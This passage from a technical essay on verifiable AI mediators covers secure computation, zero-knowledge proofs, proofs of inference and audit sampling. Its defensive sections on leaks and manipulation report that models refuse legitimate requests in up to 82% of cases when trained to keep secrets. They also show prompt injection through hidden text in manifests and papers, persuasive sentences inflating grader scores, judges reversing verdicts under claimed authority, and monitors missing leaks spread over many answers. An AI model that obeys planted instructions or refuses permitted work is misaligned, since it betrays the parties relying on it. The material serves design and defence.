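The operator should therefore not hold the machine, and neither should the agents that use the mediator or the companies that own those agents. The loading-bay firms could require the operator to rent a protected machine from a cloud provider with no stake in either firm, and to supply that provider's signed statement that it holds the machine. They would still have to trust the mediator's code, unless they or someone they hired had read it.

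## Limiting what answers reveal and how reports can sway the model

Trusted hardware can stop the operator from reading firm B's report. But even if the hardware works perfectly, firm A may still learn B's secrets from the mediator's answers, and A may word the text it gives the mediator in a way that influences the model.

### A model as the trusted third party

Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. They could each tell a friend they both trust. In 1982, Andrew Yao showed how to do without the friend by using *secure multi-party computation*, in which the parties exchange encrypted messages and learn only the result. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose a language model as the friend. The millionaires agree on four things:

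1. A model, such as Google's Gemma.
2. A prompt, which tells the model to say "first" if A's number is bigger than B's and "second" otherwise.
3. The permitted inputs, which are two 32-bit integers.
4. The permitted outputs, which are "first" and "second".

Shumailov and colleagues call this a *trusted capable model environment* and set three conditions for it. The model must be *stateless*, meaning it keeps nothing from one session to the next. The routes by which information enters and leaves must be fixed and verifiable by the parties. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Protected GPUs had no built-in way to guarantee statelessness in 2025, so an operator might have had to switch the machine off between sessions.

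Cryptography needs less computation than a trusted model to compare two numbers. But the computation it needs grows with the number of elementary logical steps, and nobody can write out those steps for a question such as whether two research groups are pursuing the same idea. Running a language model under cryptography is possible but very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model.

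An ordinary model offers a weaker guarantee than a cryptographic protocol, which rests on mathematical assumptions and sometimes on the parties not colluding. Shumailov and colleagues call their own guarantees "heuristic" and think this is partly unavoidable, because a request in ordinary language may not correspond to any exact function.

The model can also be wrong. The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether colourings of 1,000 small random graphs used three colours without giving neighbouring points the same one. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct colourings. That model is now old, but it wrote correct code for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself, which is another reason to leave calculations to code.

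### Finding a price in ten questions

Restricting the mediator to two possible outputs limits what one session reveals, but not what several sessions reveal together. Suppose a seller tells the mediator the lowest price it would accept, a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. A buyer may ask whether the seller would accept a particular price, and the mediator answers yes or no.

The buyer starts with 512. If the answer is yes, it asks about 256 next, and if the answer is no, it asks about 768. Each answer halves the number of possible prices:

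| Sessions | Prices still possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 512 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 |

After ten sessions, the buyer can offer exactly the seller's minimum and keep the whole gain from the deal, even though the mediator followed its rule every time. The problem is worse when the model has no memory of earlier sessions, because it can't detect that the tenth question is part of a series.

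Cryptography doesn't stop answers from revealing private information, because it hides everything except the output. *AnonPSI* (2023) studies protocols that tell two parties how many entries their private lists share. An attacker who runs such a protocol a few times can work out whether particular people are on the other party's list.

### Limiting the number of answers

The simplest remedy is to allow one session per matter. The buyer submits its highest price, the seller submits its lowest, and the mediator says once whether a deal is possible. Ordinary code outside the model must keep a record of closed matters and detect when a buyer reopens one by describing the same item differently.

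If the parties need several attempts, the mediator can make a yes binding at the price the buyer asked about. A buyer that starts at 512 then risks paying 512 for something the seller would have sold for 100. To avoid this, the buyer has to start low and work upwards, and ten evenly spaced offers narrow the seller's minimum only to a range of about 93.

A buyer with ten agents could have each one ask a question, so the limit on questions has to apply per owner, as it does for fleets of agents in large games. Alternatively, the mediator could cap the total number of answers it gives about one seller's minimum price, whoever asks. This requires no identity checks, but a rival could use up the allowance and leave real buyers without answers.

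Rate limits only slow the search down. At one question a day, the buyer finds the price in ten days, so a daily limit protects only secrets that change quickly, such as what a truck is carrying this morning. Rate limits also help against attackers who simply repeat a request. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a request for sensitive information failed in all five trials when the attacker sent it once, but succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times.

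The mediator can also add noise. If it gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, the most that one answer can reveal falls from 1 bit to

$$1+\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14+\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34\approx 0.19\ \text{bits}$$

Finding one price among 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the buyer now needs at least about 53 questions. But an honest buyer also gets a wrong answer one time in four. Noise also fails if the mediator generates it anew each time the buyer repeats a question. A buyer that asked 15 times and took the majority answer would be right 98% of the time. The mediator should therefore repeat its earlier answer to a repeated question. It should also cap the total number of questions, because the buyer could ask about 511, 512 and 513 instead of repeating 512.

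An operator that colludes with the buyer could undo these limits by restoring an old copy of the mediator's saved state. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes this *rollback attack* on private calculations in trusted hardware. The attack resets the record of how much the program has already revealed, and produces answers with fresh noise that an attacker can average out.

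An earlier defence updated the record after each calculation, so an attacker could stop the machine just before the update, note how long the calculation had taken, and start again. Kirschte and colleagues update the record first, in a separate store. After a crash, their program reruns only the same input with the same random seed. A mediator should likewise count a session before it starts computing the answer.

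### Answers in words

A yes-or-no answer may be enough when the question is about a price, but a firm whose work was rejected will want to know why. A written explanation gives the model many more ways to leak private information.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models as agents that had to represent one party while the other probed for information. In one example, a woman selling her car tells her agent to keep secret that she would accept $12,000. The agent can fail by naming the figure, or just by remarking that she seems "pretty motivated".

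Nine of the models failed in fewer than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused legitimate requests. On new test cases, the nine leaked a secret in 18% of conversations and wrongly refused in 9%, while the three leaked in 1% but wrongly refused in 82%. Neither better prompts nor further training produced a model that did well at both keeping secrets and answering legitimate requests. A mediator has a harder job than these agents because it holds both sides' secrets.

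Duddu and He built a working system along the lines that Shumailov and colleagues proposed, with extra protection for written answers. They tested it on three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding what several private lists have in common, and answering questions from a private database. The system has four main protections:

1. *Adversarial training* makes the model less likely to repeat secrets word for word. During training, an algorithm alters the model's internal activations in the way most likely to cause a leak, and the model learns to withhold the secret anyway. Only a small add-on changes, about 2% of the model's size.
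2. A *monitor*, which is another language model, checks each answer for secrets, including hints and paraphrases. If it finds one, a *paraphraser* rewrites the answer without it. If the monitor's verdict is unreadable, the system treats the answer as a leak.
3. *Fixed-length decoding* hides how long the answer is. A longer answer normally takes longer to generate, so an observer with a clock might guess how many items the lists share. The model therefore always generates the same number of tokens and fills the unused space with padding.
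4. A *chain of attestations* links each answer to its origins. The hardware signs fingerprints of the model's weights and of each private input. It then signs a fingerprint of the prompt, those earlier attestations and the output together, so nobody can swap one part without breaking the chain. Further attestations cover the monitor's verdict and any rewriting.

For databases, the program also reads every record in the same order for every question, so the operator can't tell which ones were relevant. This cut an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 63% to 5%.

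A program's running time can leak private data even when its output has a strong formal privacy guarantee. Kirschte and colleagues timed a machine-learning program on deliberately tiny datasets and detected one extra record 29% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. The program's output was differentially private with ε = 0.1, so someone who saw only the output could have detected the record at most about 0.22% of the time at that false-alarm rate.

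Duddu and He ran their system on an Intel TDX virtual machine with 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory, and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The main models were Ministral 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B, and Qwen3-8B was both the monitor and the paraphraser. The table shows how often answers about a private document leaked a secret, directly or indirectly. "Hostile" questions were optimised to extract secrets, while "indirect" ones asked the model to describe the secrets or spell them out.

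| Model and questions | Original model | Adversarial training | Training, monitor and paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, hostile | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Gemma, hostile | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo, hostile | 59% | 21% | 2% |
| Ministral, indirect | 64% | 21% | 2% |
| Gemma, indirect | 49% | 34% | 5% |
| OLMo, indirect | 66% | 19% | 3% |

Leakage in the other two tasks was also 5% or less with every protection on. But adversarial training raised leakage on ordinary questions about the document from at most 2% to between 6% and 12%, and the monitor and paraphraser had to bring it back down.

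The protections reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. On a 100-point scale of agreement with the correct answers, scores on the document task fell by 1 to 2 points. On the list task, Gemma's score fell from 78 to 64, while the other two models' scores barely changed. Accuracy on general tests of knowledge and common sense fell by 0.6 to 5.3 points.

The monitor and paraphraser took most of the extra time. A model alone needed 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question about the document. Monitoring added 8.6 seconds, and rewriting a flagged answer added another 29.4. The hardware attestations added less than 0.2% to the running time in all three tasks, plus about a minute at startup to fingerprint the weights. These delays are short enough for a loading-bay mediator. The database method is harder to scale because it needs more computation as the number of records grows, and the researchers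 consider it impractical above 100,000.

A mediator may leak more than these figures suggest. The researchers labeled the secrets in advance with software that detected only people's names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, so the tests are little evidence of whether the system would protect a minimum price or the fact that a load can wait until noon. Another copy of the monitor's model judged whether answers leaked indirectly, so it may have missed the same hints the monitor did. On the list task, the monitor caught only 75% of OLMo's leaks. It also checks one answer at a time, so it might well approve all ten answers that together reveal the seller's price.

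### Reports written to sway the model

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model is supposed to treat as data. Firm A could put a line in its cargo manifest, in white text on a white background, telling the mediator to rate A's load as the most urgent. People already try this on AI systems that review scientific papers. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an audit in July 2025 found 18 preprints with such hidden instructions.

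These attacks often work. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), they succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials on models that process industrial documents. The rate was 62.8% for procurement, which is probably the task closest to a mediator's work. In two sets of paper-review tests in *LongPIBench* (2026), models did what the attacker wanted in 2–3% of cases without an attack and in 88–100% with one.

An attacker may be able to sway a model with persuasive language alone, without giving it an instruction. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to incorrect mathematical solutions and asked 14 models to score them from 0 to 5. The most effective kind of sentence claimed that the solution matched the model's own past assessments. On one set of problems, this raised the average score GPT-3.5 gave by 8%. The most resistant model, GPT-4o, still gave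 scores up to 4.2% higher. Larger models were not much harder to sway, and warnings in the prompt only partly helped. These models are old, but an agent could easily try the same appeal on a mediator that keeps records of past cases.

Models that make purchases can also be persuaded. In *AgentLAB* (2026), a shopping agent saw a suitable item for $13.71 but bought one for $49.99 after reading planted claims such as "Premium lasts 3× longer".

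Even a change of style can sway an AI reviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points out of ten on average. Text tuned to the reviewers raised them by 1.21. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes such tuning, in which an attacker searches for wordings that the model scores higher but human experts would rate the same. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) argues that developers can patch the weakness to hidden instructions, but that sensitivity to presentation is a deeper flaw in AI reviewing.

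To tune a report, an agent needs feedback from the mediator or a copy of the mediator's model. Limits on sessions cut off the feedback. But Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation in practice requires an open model, which attackers can practise on in private. The agents therefore have to weigh being able to check the model against making it easier to manipulate.

A party that has lost may also try to argue with the mediator. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that AI judges gave consistent verdicts when asked again, but often reversed them when someone challenged the decision, especially by claiming authority. A mediator should therefore not reopen a decision in conversation with the losing party. An appeal should go to a new session where the model gets both sides' evidence and neither party can argue with it.

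### Defences outside the model

A common defence is to mark untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the operator's instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a test in which marking cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, though an attacker who knows the markings may be able to fake them. Filters that look for instructions also miss false claims that contain no instructions, but such claims don't always work. In another experiment the paper cites, planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models.

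*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into input fields. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text. Language models have no reliable internal barrier between instructions and data, so the designer has to build one outside the model.

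Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, did this with two models. One reads the untrusted text but can't take any action. The other acts, but receives only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry an instruction.

| Task | Successful attacks, before → after | Tasks completed without an attack, before → after |
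|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The defence did not hurt performance in scheduling, where a list of times holds almost everything that matters. It did much worse in bug fixing, because a bug report contains details that don't fit in a form. Loading-bay reports are more like scheduling, while disputes over the quality of work are more like bug fixing. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) offers only weak further support for separating the two roles. Injected text strongly influenced every AI reviewing system tested. But one system's scores changed only mildly when a separate model did the scoring, possibly in part because its final reviewer never received the injected text.

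A mediator has a problem that these agents don't, because an attacker may only need to influence a number the model records. If A's message leads the reading model to record a delay cost of 10 instead of 3, A may go first even though no instruction reached the code that decides. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception.

This gap closes if the mediator handles each message in a separate call and follows a rule that meets the honesty constraints, because the injection then helps A no more than an ordinary lie would.

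There may be no such rule for a dispute about whether a market analysis was thorough. The mediator then needs evidence that neither party wrote, and the operator should test the model with hostile reports before launch. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model, can also be used to sway it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites experiments in which attacks through the system prompt succeeded more often than attacks through submitted text, by 15 percentage points on average. This is another reason for the attestation to cover the prompt.

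## Proving that the announced rule was followed

Attestation can show which program a mediator ran, but only if the chip is sound. Cryptography can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's maker or on who holds the machine. The process has five steps:

1. Before anyone reports, the operator publishes the recommendation rule, or a *cryptographic commitment* to it. A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret now and lets others check it later.
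2. Each agent sends its report privately and publishes a commitment to it.
3. The operator and the agents draw a random seed that none of them controls.
4. The mediator computes the recommendations and sends each agent its own.
5. The operator proves to each agent that its recommendation follows from the committed rule, the committed reports and the seed.

The order matters because an operator that could change the rule after reading the reports could tailor it to favour firm A, and a firm that knew the seed in advance could choose its report to suit the seed. The commitments to the reports stop the operator from replacing firm B's report.

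### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The simplest commitment uses a *hash function*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. Suppose B reports that an hour's delay would cost it 3, and costs are whole numbers from 0 to 10. If B published the fingerprint of "3", A could compute the fingerprints of all eleven possible reports and see which one matched. B therefore adds a long random number to its report and publishes the fingerprint of the two together. This commitment is *hiding*, because A can't guess the random number. It is also *binding*, because B can't find a different cost and random number with the same fingerprint. To open the commitment, B reveals its report and the random number.

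Opening a commitment reveals the secret, whereas a *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about the secret is true and reveals nothing else. Liu and Green (2025) list the three standard requirements in *zk-agreements*: an honest prover can always convince the verifier (completeness), nobody has a realistic chance of proving a false statement (soundness), and someone who doesn't know the secret could produce a convincing imitation of the proof (zero knowledge).

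A small example shows how all three can hold. Take only the remainder after dividing by 23, so that 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 becomes 12. Everyone knows the numbers 3 and 12, and the operator wants to prove to B that it knows which power of 3 gives 12, without revealing that the answer is 4:

1. The operator picks a random number, 7, and sends B the remainder of 3<sup>7</sup>, which is 2.
2. B replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
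3. The operator computes 7 + 3 × 4 = 19. Powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps here, so it sends 19 − 11 = 8.
4. B checks that 3<sup>8</sup> and 2 × 12<sup>3</sup> leave the same remainder. Both leave 6.

An operator that didn't know the exponent could prepare for only one of the eleven challenges, so it would usually fail. The reply of 8 doesn't reveal the 4, because the random 7 masks it. Anyone could forge this exchange afterwards by choosing the challenge 3 and the reply 8, then calculating the first message, 2. The exchange convinces B only because B picked the challenge after seeing the first message. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and usually replace B's challenge with a hash of the earlier messages, so that the operator can send the whole proof at once.

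### Drawing a seed that nobody controls

Under the 5.25 rule, the mediator should recommend (Go, Wait) on 25% of mornings. But suppose the operator favours A and can try ten seeds before announcing one. The probability that at least one of them gives (Go, Wait) is

$$1-0.75^{10}\approx 0.94$$

The operator could then prove that it applied the rule correctly to the seed it announced, but the proof is worth little unless the agents also know where the seed came from.

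One remedy is for everyone to contribute to the seed. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) describes a method for doing this. At the loading bay, the seed would be two bits, where 00 and 01 mean (Wait, Wait), 10 means (Go, Wait) and 11 means (Wait, Go).

1. The operator picks two random bits, say 01, and publishes commitments to them.
2. A and B each send two random bits, say 11 and 00.
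3. Each 1 from a firm flips the operator's bit in the same position. A's 11 turns 01 into 10, and B's 00 changes nothing, so the mediator recommends (Go, Wait).

The operator fixed its bits before seeing the firms' bits, so it can't steer the result. The firms never see the operator's bits, so they don't learn the seed and can't work out each other's recommendations. The operator can still prove to each firm that it used the right seed, because the flips can be applied directly to the commitments.

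This fails if A colludes with the operator and sends its bits last, because A can then choose whichever result it wants. The firms should therefore commit to their bits before either reveals them. Even then, A could wait for B to reveal, see that the result will be bad for it, and refuse to reveal its own bits. If the mediator responded with a fresh draw, A's chance of getting (Go, Wait) would rise from 25% to about 44%. Recommending (Wait, Go) whenever A refuses would remove its incentive to do so.

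Another remedy is a *verifiable random function*, which turns a secret key and an input into a random-looking output, along with a proof that the output is correct. Each key gives only one valid output for each input, so the operator can't rerun the function to get a different result. But the operator must fix its key before anyone knows the input, or it could try several keys and pick the output it prefers. Even with the key fixed, if the input is just the date, the operator can calculate a year of recommendations in advance and sell them to A. If the input includes something A chooses, A and the operator can try different values until they get a result they like.

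A *public randomness beacon* avoids these problems by publishing fresh random numbers at set times. Canetti and colleagues mention the one run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The operator could announce that it will always use the beacon's first number after 6 a.m. It should feed this number into its verifiable random function to produce the seed, so that nobody knows the seed in advance and only the operator knows it that morning. If it used the beacon's number directly as the seed, both firms could compute the whole draw. Once the trucks have left, the operator can publish the seed and its proof. The firms still have to trust whoever runs the beacon not to choose the numbers or leak them early.

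### Committing to a rule without disclosing it

An operator may have good reason to keep its rule secret, for example because the rule would reveal its costs. The poet Goethe once offered a publisher a work at a secret minimum price, which he left with his lawyer. The publisher was to make an offer without knowing the price, but the lawyer leaked it, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

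Canetti and colleagues, who revised their paper in June 2026, show how to do without the lawyer. Their protocol works for any rule that a computer can run:

1. A public random draw supplies the numbers that the cryptography needs.
2. The designer publishes a commitment to the rule, with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule has certain properties. These might be that no agent loses by joining and that none gains by lying.
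3. The agents check the proof and report their types.
4. If the rule is random, a second public draw supplies its random bits.
5. The designer announces the outcome and proves that the committed rule produces it from those reports and bits.

The designer never discloses the rule, even afterwards. Agents learn only its proven properties, the outcome, and whatever follows from these.

Their simplest example is a seller with a hidden price. Suppose the price is a whole number from 0 to 7 and the seller chooses 5, which is 101 in binary. Using remainders after division by 23 again, the seller commits to each 1 with a random power of 3 and to each 0 with a random power of 2:

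| Binary digit of the price | Secret calculation | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3<sup>4</sup> | 12 |
| 0 | 2<sup>7</sup> | 13 |
| 1 | 3<sup>2</sup> | 9 |

No one can learn the digits from the commitments, because each published number is a power of both 2 and 3. For instance, 12 is also the remainder of 2<sup>10</sup>. With numbers this small, the seller could find that second exponent and claim that the first digit was 0, but finding it is infeasible when the numbers are very large, so the seller is bound to its price.

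The buyer now reports the most it would pay. If it reports 6, the seller reveals the price and the three exponents, and the buyer checks them and pays 5. If it reports 4, there is no sale, and the seller has to prove that its price is at least 5. A three-digit binary number is at least 5 if its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. The seller therefore proves that it knows a power of 3 that gives 12, and a power of 3 that gives either 13 or 9, without showing which of the two. The buyer learns only that the price is 5, 6 or 7.

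No buyer can gain by lying about its value to this seller, whatever the hidden price is. For other rules, the seller has to prove this. In another of the paper's examples, a buyer can pay one hidden price for a 50% chance of getting an item and a second for the other 50%. The rule sells each 50% chance only if half the buyer's reported value is at least the price of that chance, and it never sells the second without the first. If the first price is 30 and the second is 10, a buyer with a value of 50 gets nothing by telling the truth, because half its value is only 25. If it claims a value of 60, it gets the item for 40, which is 10 less than its true value. Canetti and colleagues show that honesty is always best for the buyer if and only if the first price is no higher than the second. The seller can prove that its two committed prices meet this condition without revealing either.

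These guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic attacker to solve. In the simple examples, the problem is finding exponents, which a large quantum computer could do, though designers could switch to other problems. An attacker also has a tiny chance of guessing a secret. Finally, the seller must not choose the starting numbers itself. A seller that knew that 3 is the remainder of 2<sup>8</sup> could open any of the commitments above as either a 0 or a 1.

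Proving that a simple rule was followed takes little computation, and the researchers say their auction examples could run on smartwatches. But the main protocol has agents announce their types publicly, so it protects the designer's secrets and not the agents'. A mediator usually needs to protect the agents' secrets instead. An earlier version of the paper sketches how a principal could commit to a correlated equilibrium, prove that obeying is in every agent's interest, and privately give each agent its recommendation with a proof. Hiding the reports from the operator as well requires secure multi-party computation, which is much slower. It also gives agents new ways to threaten each other during the calculation, and a large enough group could corrupt the result.

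### Why a model's answer does not repeat exactly

If the rule is ordinary code, an auditor who has the reports and the seed can run it again. But a language model may give a different answer the second time, even with the same input and seed.

Rounding can make an AI model give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but their results also depend on the order in which they add numbers, which varies with the type of chip, the software and how many other requests they are processing. If two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer.

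*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model ran the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always picked its top-rated word. Software that always adds numbers in the same order can prevent this variation if the hardware stays the same. A mediator's operator can choose its own hardware and software, so it should use such a setup and publish the details.

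### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Running a trained model is called *inference*. A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. The agents don't need the model's weights or a GPU to check the proof. In a fully zero-knowledge system, the weights and the other agents' reports can stay secret.

The obstacle is the time the operator needs to produce the proof. Dividing the published times by the number of tokens gives the following:

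| System | Model | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | 0.39 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | 13 billion parameters | 0.26 seconds |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.015–0.024 seconds |

The systems differ in what they prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is designed for proofs about training, and its proving time covers one pass over 512 tokens. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time per parameter and token that is 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's, partly because of a faster GPU. Its proofs fix every rounding step, so the output is exactly repeatable, but they are not yet zero-knowledge. The paper also reports that another system, FlashProve, produced zero-knowledge proofs in a similar time per active parameter on a much larger model.

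A loading-bay mediator that processed 1,000 tokens each morning would need 15 to 24 seconds for the proof at Sable's speed. That is fast enough for two trucks but slow for a busy service. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. The two with a reported comparison take between 24 and about 1,000 times as long as running the model without a proof. Speed also depends heavily on hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, took almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor.

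Older estimates were far more pessimistic. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculated that zkLLM would need weeks to generate proofs for a 2,000-token answer. That calculation appears to assume a separate proof for each token, but zkLLM's published time of 803 seconds covers about 2,000 tokens at once. Even so, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, describes such systems as early-stage infrastructure.

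Operators can save time by splitting up the work or proving only part of it. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of the layers, on models as large as Llama 2 70B. Sampling works well for catching an operator that has swapped the whole model. But if the operator changed just one of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers, a random check of eight would catch it only 10% of the time.

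*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, then opens only those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama 2 7B, and the verifier can check the opened values in about 12 milliseconds. A full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds in the same tests. The drawback is that the operator has to reveal the opened values and the weights that go with them.

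### Recomputation and fingerprints

Having a second party run the model again, allowing for rounding differences, usually takes less computation. The second party already has the finished answer, so it can process all the words at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating them.

Karvonen and colleagues make this check precise by sharing the random seed. Many systems pick each word by adding random noise to the model's rating of every possible word and taking the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed, it knows the noise. Let ℓ<sub>i</sub> be its own rating of word *i*, *g*<sub>i</sub> the noise, *T* the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice is) and *c* the word the operator claims the model picked. The verifier computes

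$$\text{gap}=\max_i(\ell_i+T g_i)-(\ell_c+T g_c)$$

The gap is zero if both sides pick the same word. Suppose the mediator's model is recording B's delay cost, and the verifier's totals are 8.1 for "3" and 5.2 for "10". If the operator claims that the model wrote "10", the gap is 2.9, too large to be a rounding error. But if "4" has a total of 8.09, the operator could claim the model wrote "4" and blame rounding. An operator can therefore choose between nearly tied words unless the setup is exactly repeatable.

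In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of words matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the correct model from a cheaper version with 4-bit weights. Smaller changes, such as compressing the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The smallest changes were sometimes undetectable with the standard score when the operator and verifier used different GPUs. These figures apply to changes that affect every answer, such as using a cheaper model. If an operator alters a single word, the verifier has only that word's gap as evidence.

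Another approach is to record a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Ong and colleagues save the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, using 258 bytes each time. A verifier runs the model on the same text and compares the values. In their tests, honest runs differed in at most 28 of the 128 values, even on different GPUs. When they added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 values differed. With a threshold of 38 differing values, the method produced no false positives or false negatives. They warn that it may miss small prompt changes or slight retraining, and Karvonen and colleagues add that it struggles with reduced-precision models.

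A more serious weakness for a mediator is that fingerprints show only that the approved model processed the text, not that it generated the text. An operator could write a delay cost of 10 by hand, run the finished form through the approved model, and submit a valid fingerprint. The verifier therefore needs the seed check as well.

If the operator won't share its seeds, an auditor can only compare the statistics of many answers with those of answers from a trusted copy of the model. One such test generates 100 reference answers for each prompt and still can't reliably detect a model with 8-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues also defeated a simple statistical test by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper model until its average score looked right.

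| Check | Main cost | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | About 0.02–0.9 seconds per token | Changes to parts the proof doesn't cover |
| Rerun with a shared seed | One fast pass through the model | A choice between nearly tied words |
| Fingerprint | 8 bytes per token and a rerun | Words that the model didn't choose |
| Statistics of many answers | Many reference answers | An occasional altered decision |

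All the rerun methods require a verifier that has the model's weights, the prompt and the agents' reports. At the loading bay, neither firm can be the verifier, but an independent auditor or a second program in trusted hardware could be.

### How many sessions to recheck

A mediator that handles thousands of sessions can have an auditor recheck a random sample. The operator first publishes a numbered list of commitments to the reports, seed and output of every session. A public beacon selects the sample only after the list is published, because an operator that knew the sample in advance could behave honestly in just those sessions. The operator can't delete any reports until the sample is selected.

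Suppose the operator alters a fraction *f* of sessions, and a recheck always catches an altered one. If the auditor rechecks *n* sessions, the probability of finding at least one altered session is about

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

To be 95% sure of catching an operator that alters one session in a hundred, the auditor needs 299 rechecks:

| Share of sessions altered | Rechecks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
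|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Firm B would need to watch the bay for nearly 17,000 mornings to detect the same 1% rate. Rechecking is much faster because it tests each recommendation directly. The loading bay has only about 250 working mornings a year, so its auditor might as well recheck every recommendation.

If a recheck catches an altered session only 80% of the time, the auditor needs 373 rechecks instead of 299. If it also wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions, an honest operator should expect about three false alarms in 299 rechecks. The auditor then needs a more exact method, such as a rerun on identical hardware, to settle each alarm.

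Sampling gives little protection against an operator that cheats once, when the stakes are highest. If the operator alters one of 10,000 sessions, rechecking 299 at random will catch it only about 3% of the time. The operator should provide a full proof, or submit to a recheck, for every session above an agreed value.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Proving that the operator followed its rule, or that the agents will obey it, does not show that the rule is fair. B should ask for a proof of the property it cares about, such as an average payoff of at least 5 for each firm. Canetti and colleagues note that such proofs work only for properties that someone can state formally, so they can't show that a rule respects the spirit of a regulation. If the rule includes a language model, a proof that the approved model processed B's message doesn't show that the model interpreted it fairly or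 that its weights contain no hidden behaviour.

A proof also doesn't show that the reports were true. Liu and Green apply their system to a rental deposit. The tenant and landlord commit to a confidential agreement, and an evaluator gives a program in trusted hardware data about how well they kept it. The program calculates how to split the deposit, and a zero-knowledge proof links the result to the committed agreement. If the evaluator reports damage that never happened, the tenant will lose money and the proof will still be valid. The calculation also depends on the hardware, and the researchers assume that nobody physically tampers with it.

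Finally, proofs about the protocol don't cover what happens outside it. The loading-bay operator could commit to the best rule, use a random seed and give B a valid proof that every recommendation was correct, but still phone A each morning to say what it had told B.

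## What published code and weights let agents check

A proof that the mediator followed its rule is useful to firm B only if B knows what that rule will do. A commitment is *legible* if agents can predict the mediator's behaviour from what they can inspect. Publishing a language model's weights isn't enough to make a commitment legible, because nobody can read billions of numbers as a rule.

### From source code to the running program

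A program called a compiler turns the source code that people read into a *binary*, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Attestation gives B the fingerprint of a binary. To check that the binary came from the published source, B has to compile the source and compare fingerprints.

The comparison can fail even if the operator is honest. A compiler may insert the date or a folder name into the binary, and a single different byte changes the fingerprint. A *reproducible build* removes these differences. The operator publishes the source, the exact version of every tool and library, and a fixed date for the compiler to use, so anyone who follows the same build steps gets an identical file.

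The libraries need fingerprints too, because most programs download them from public collections during the build. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 popular download tools would detect malicious code that a compromised collection had added to a legitimate library. Only two tools checked every library they downloaded.

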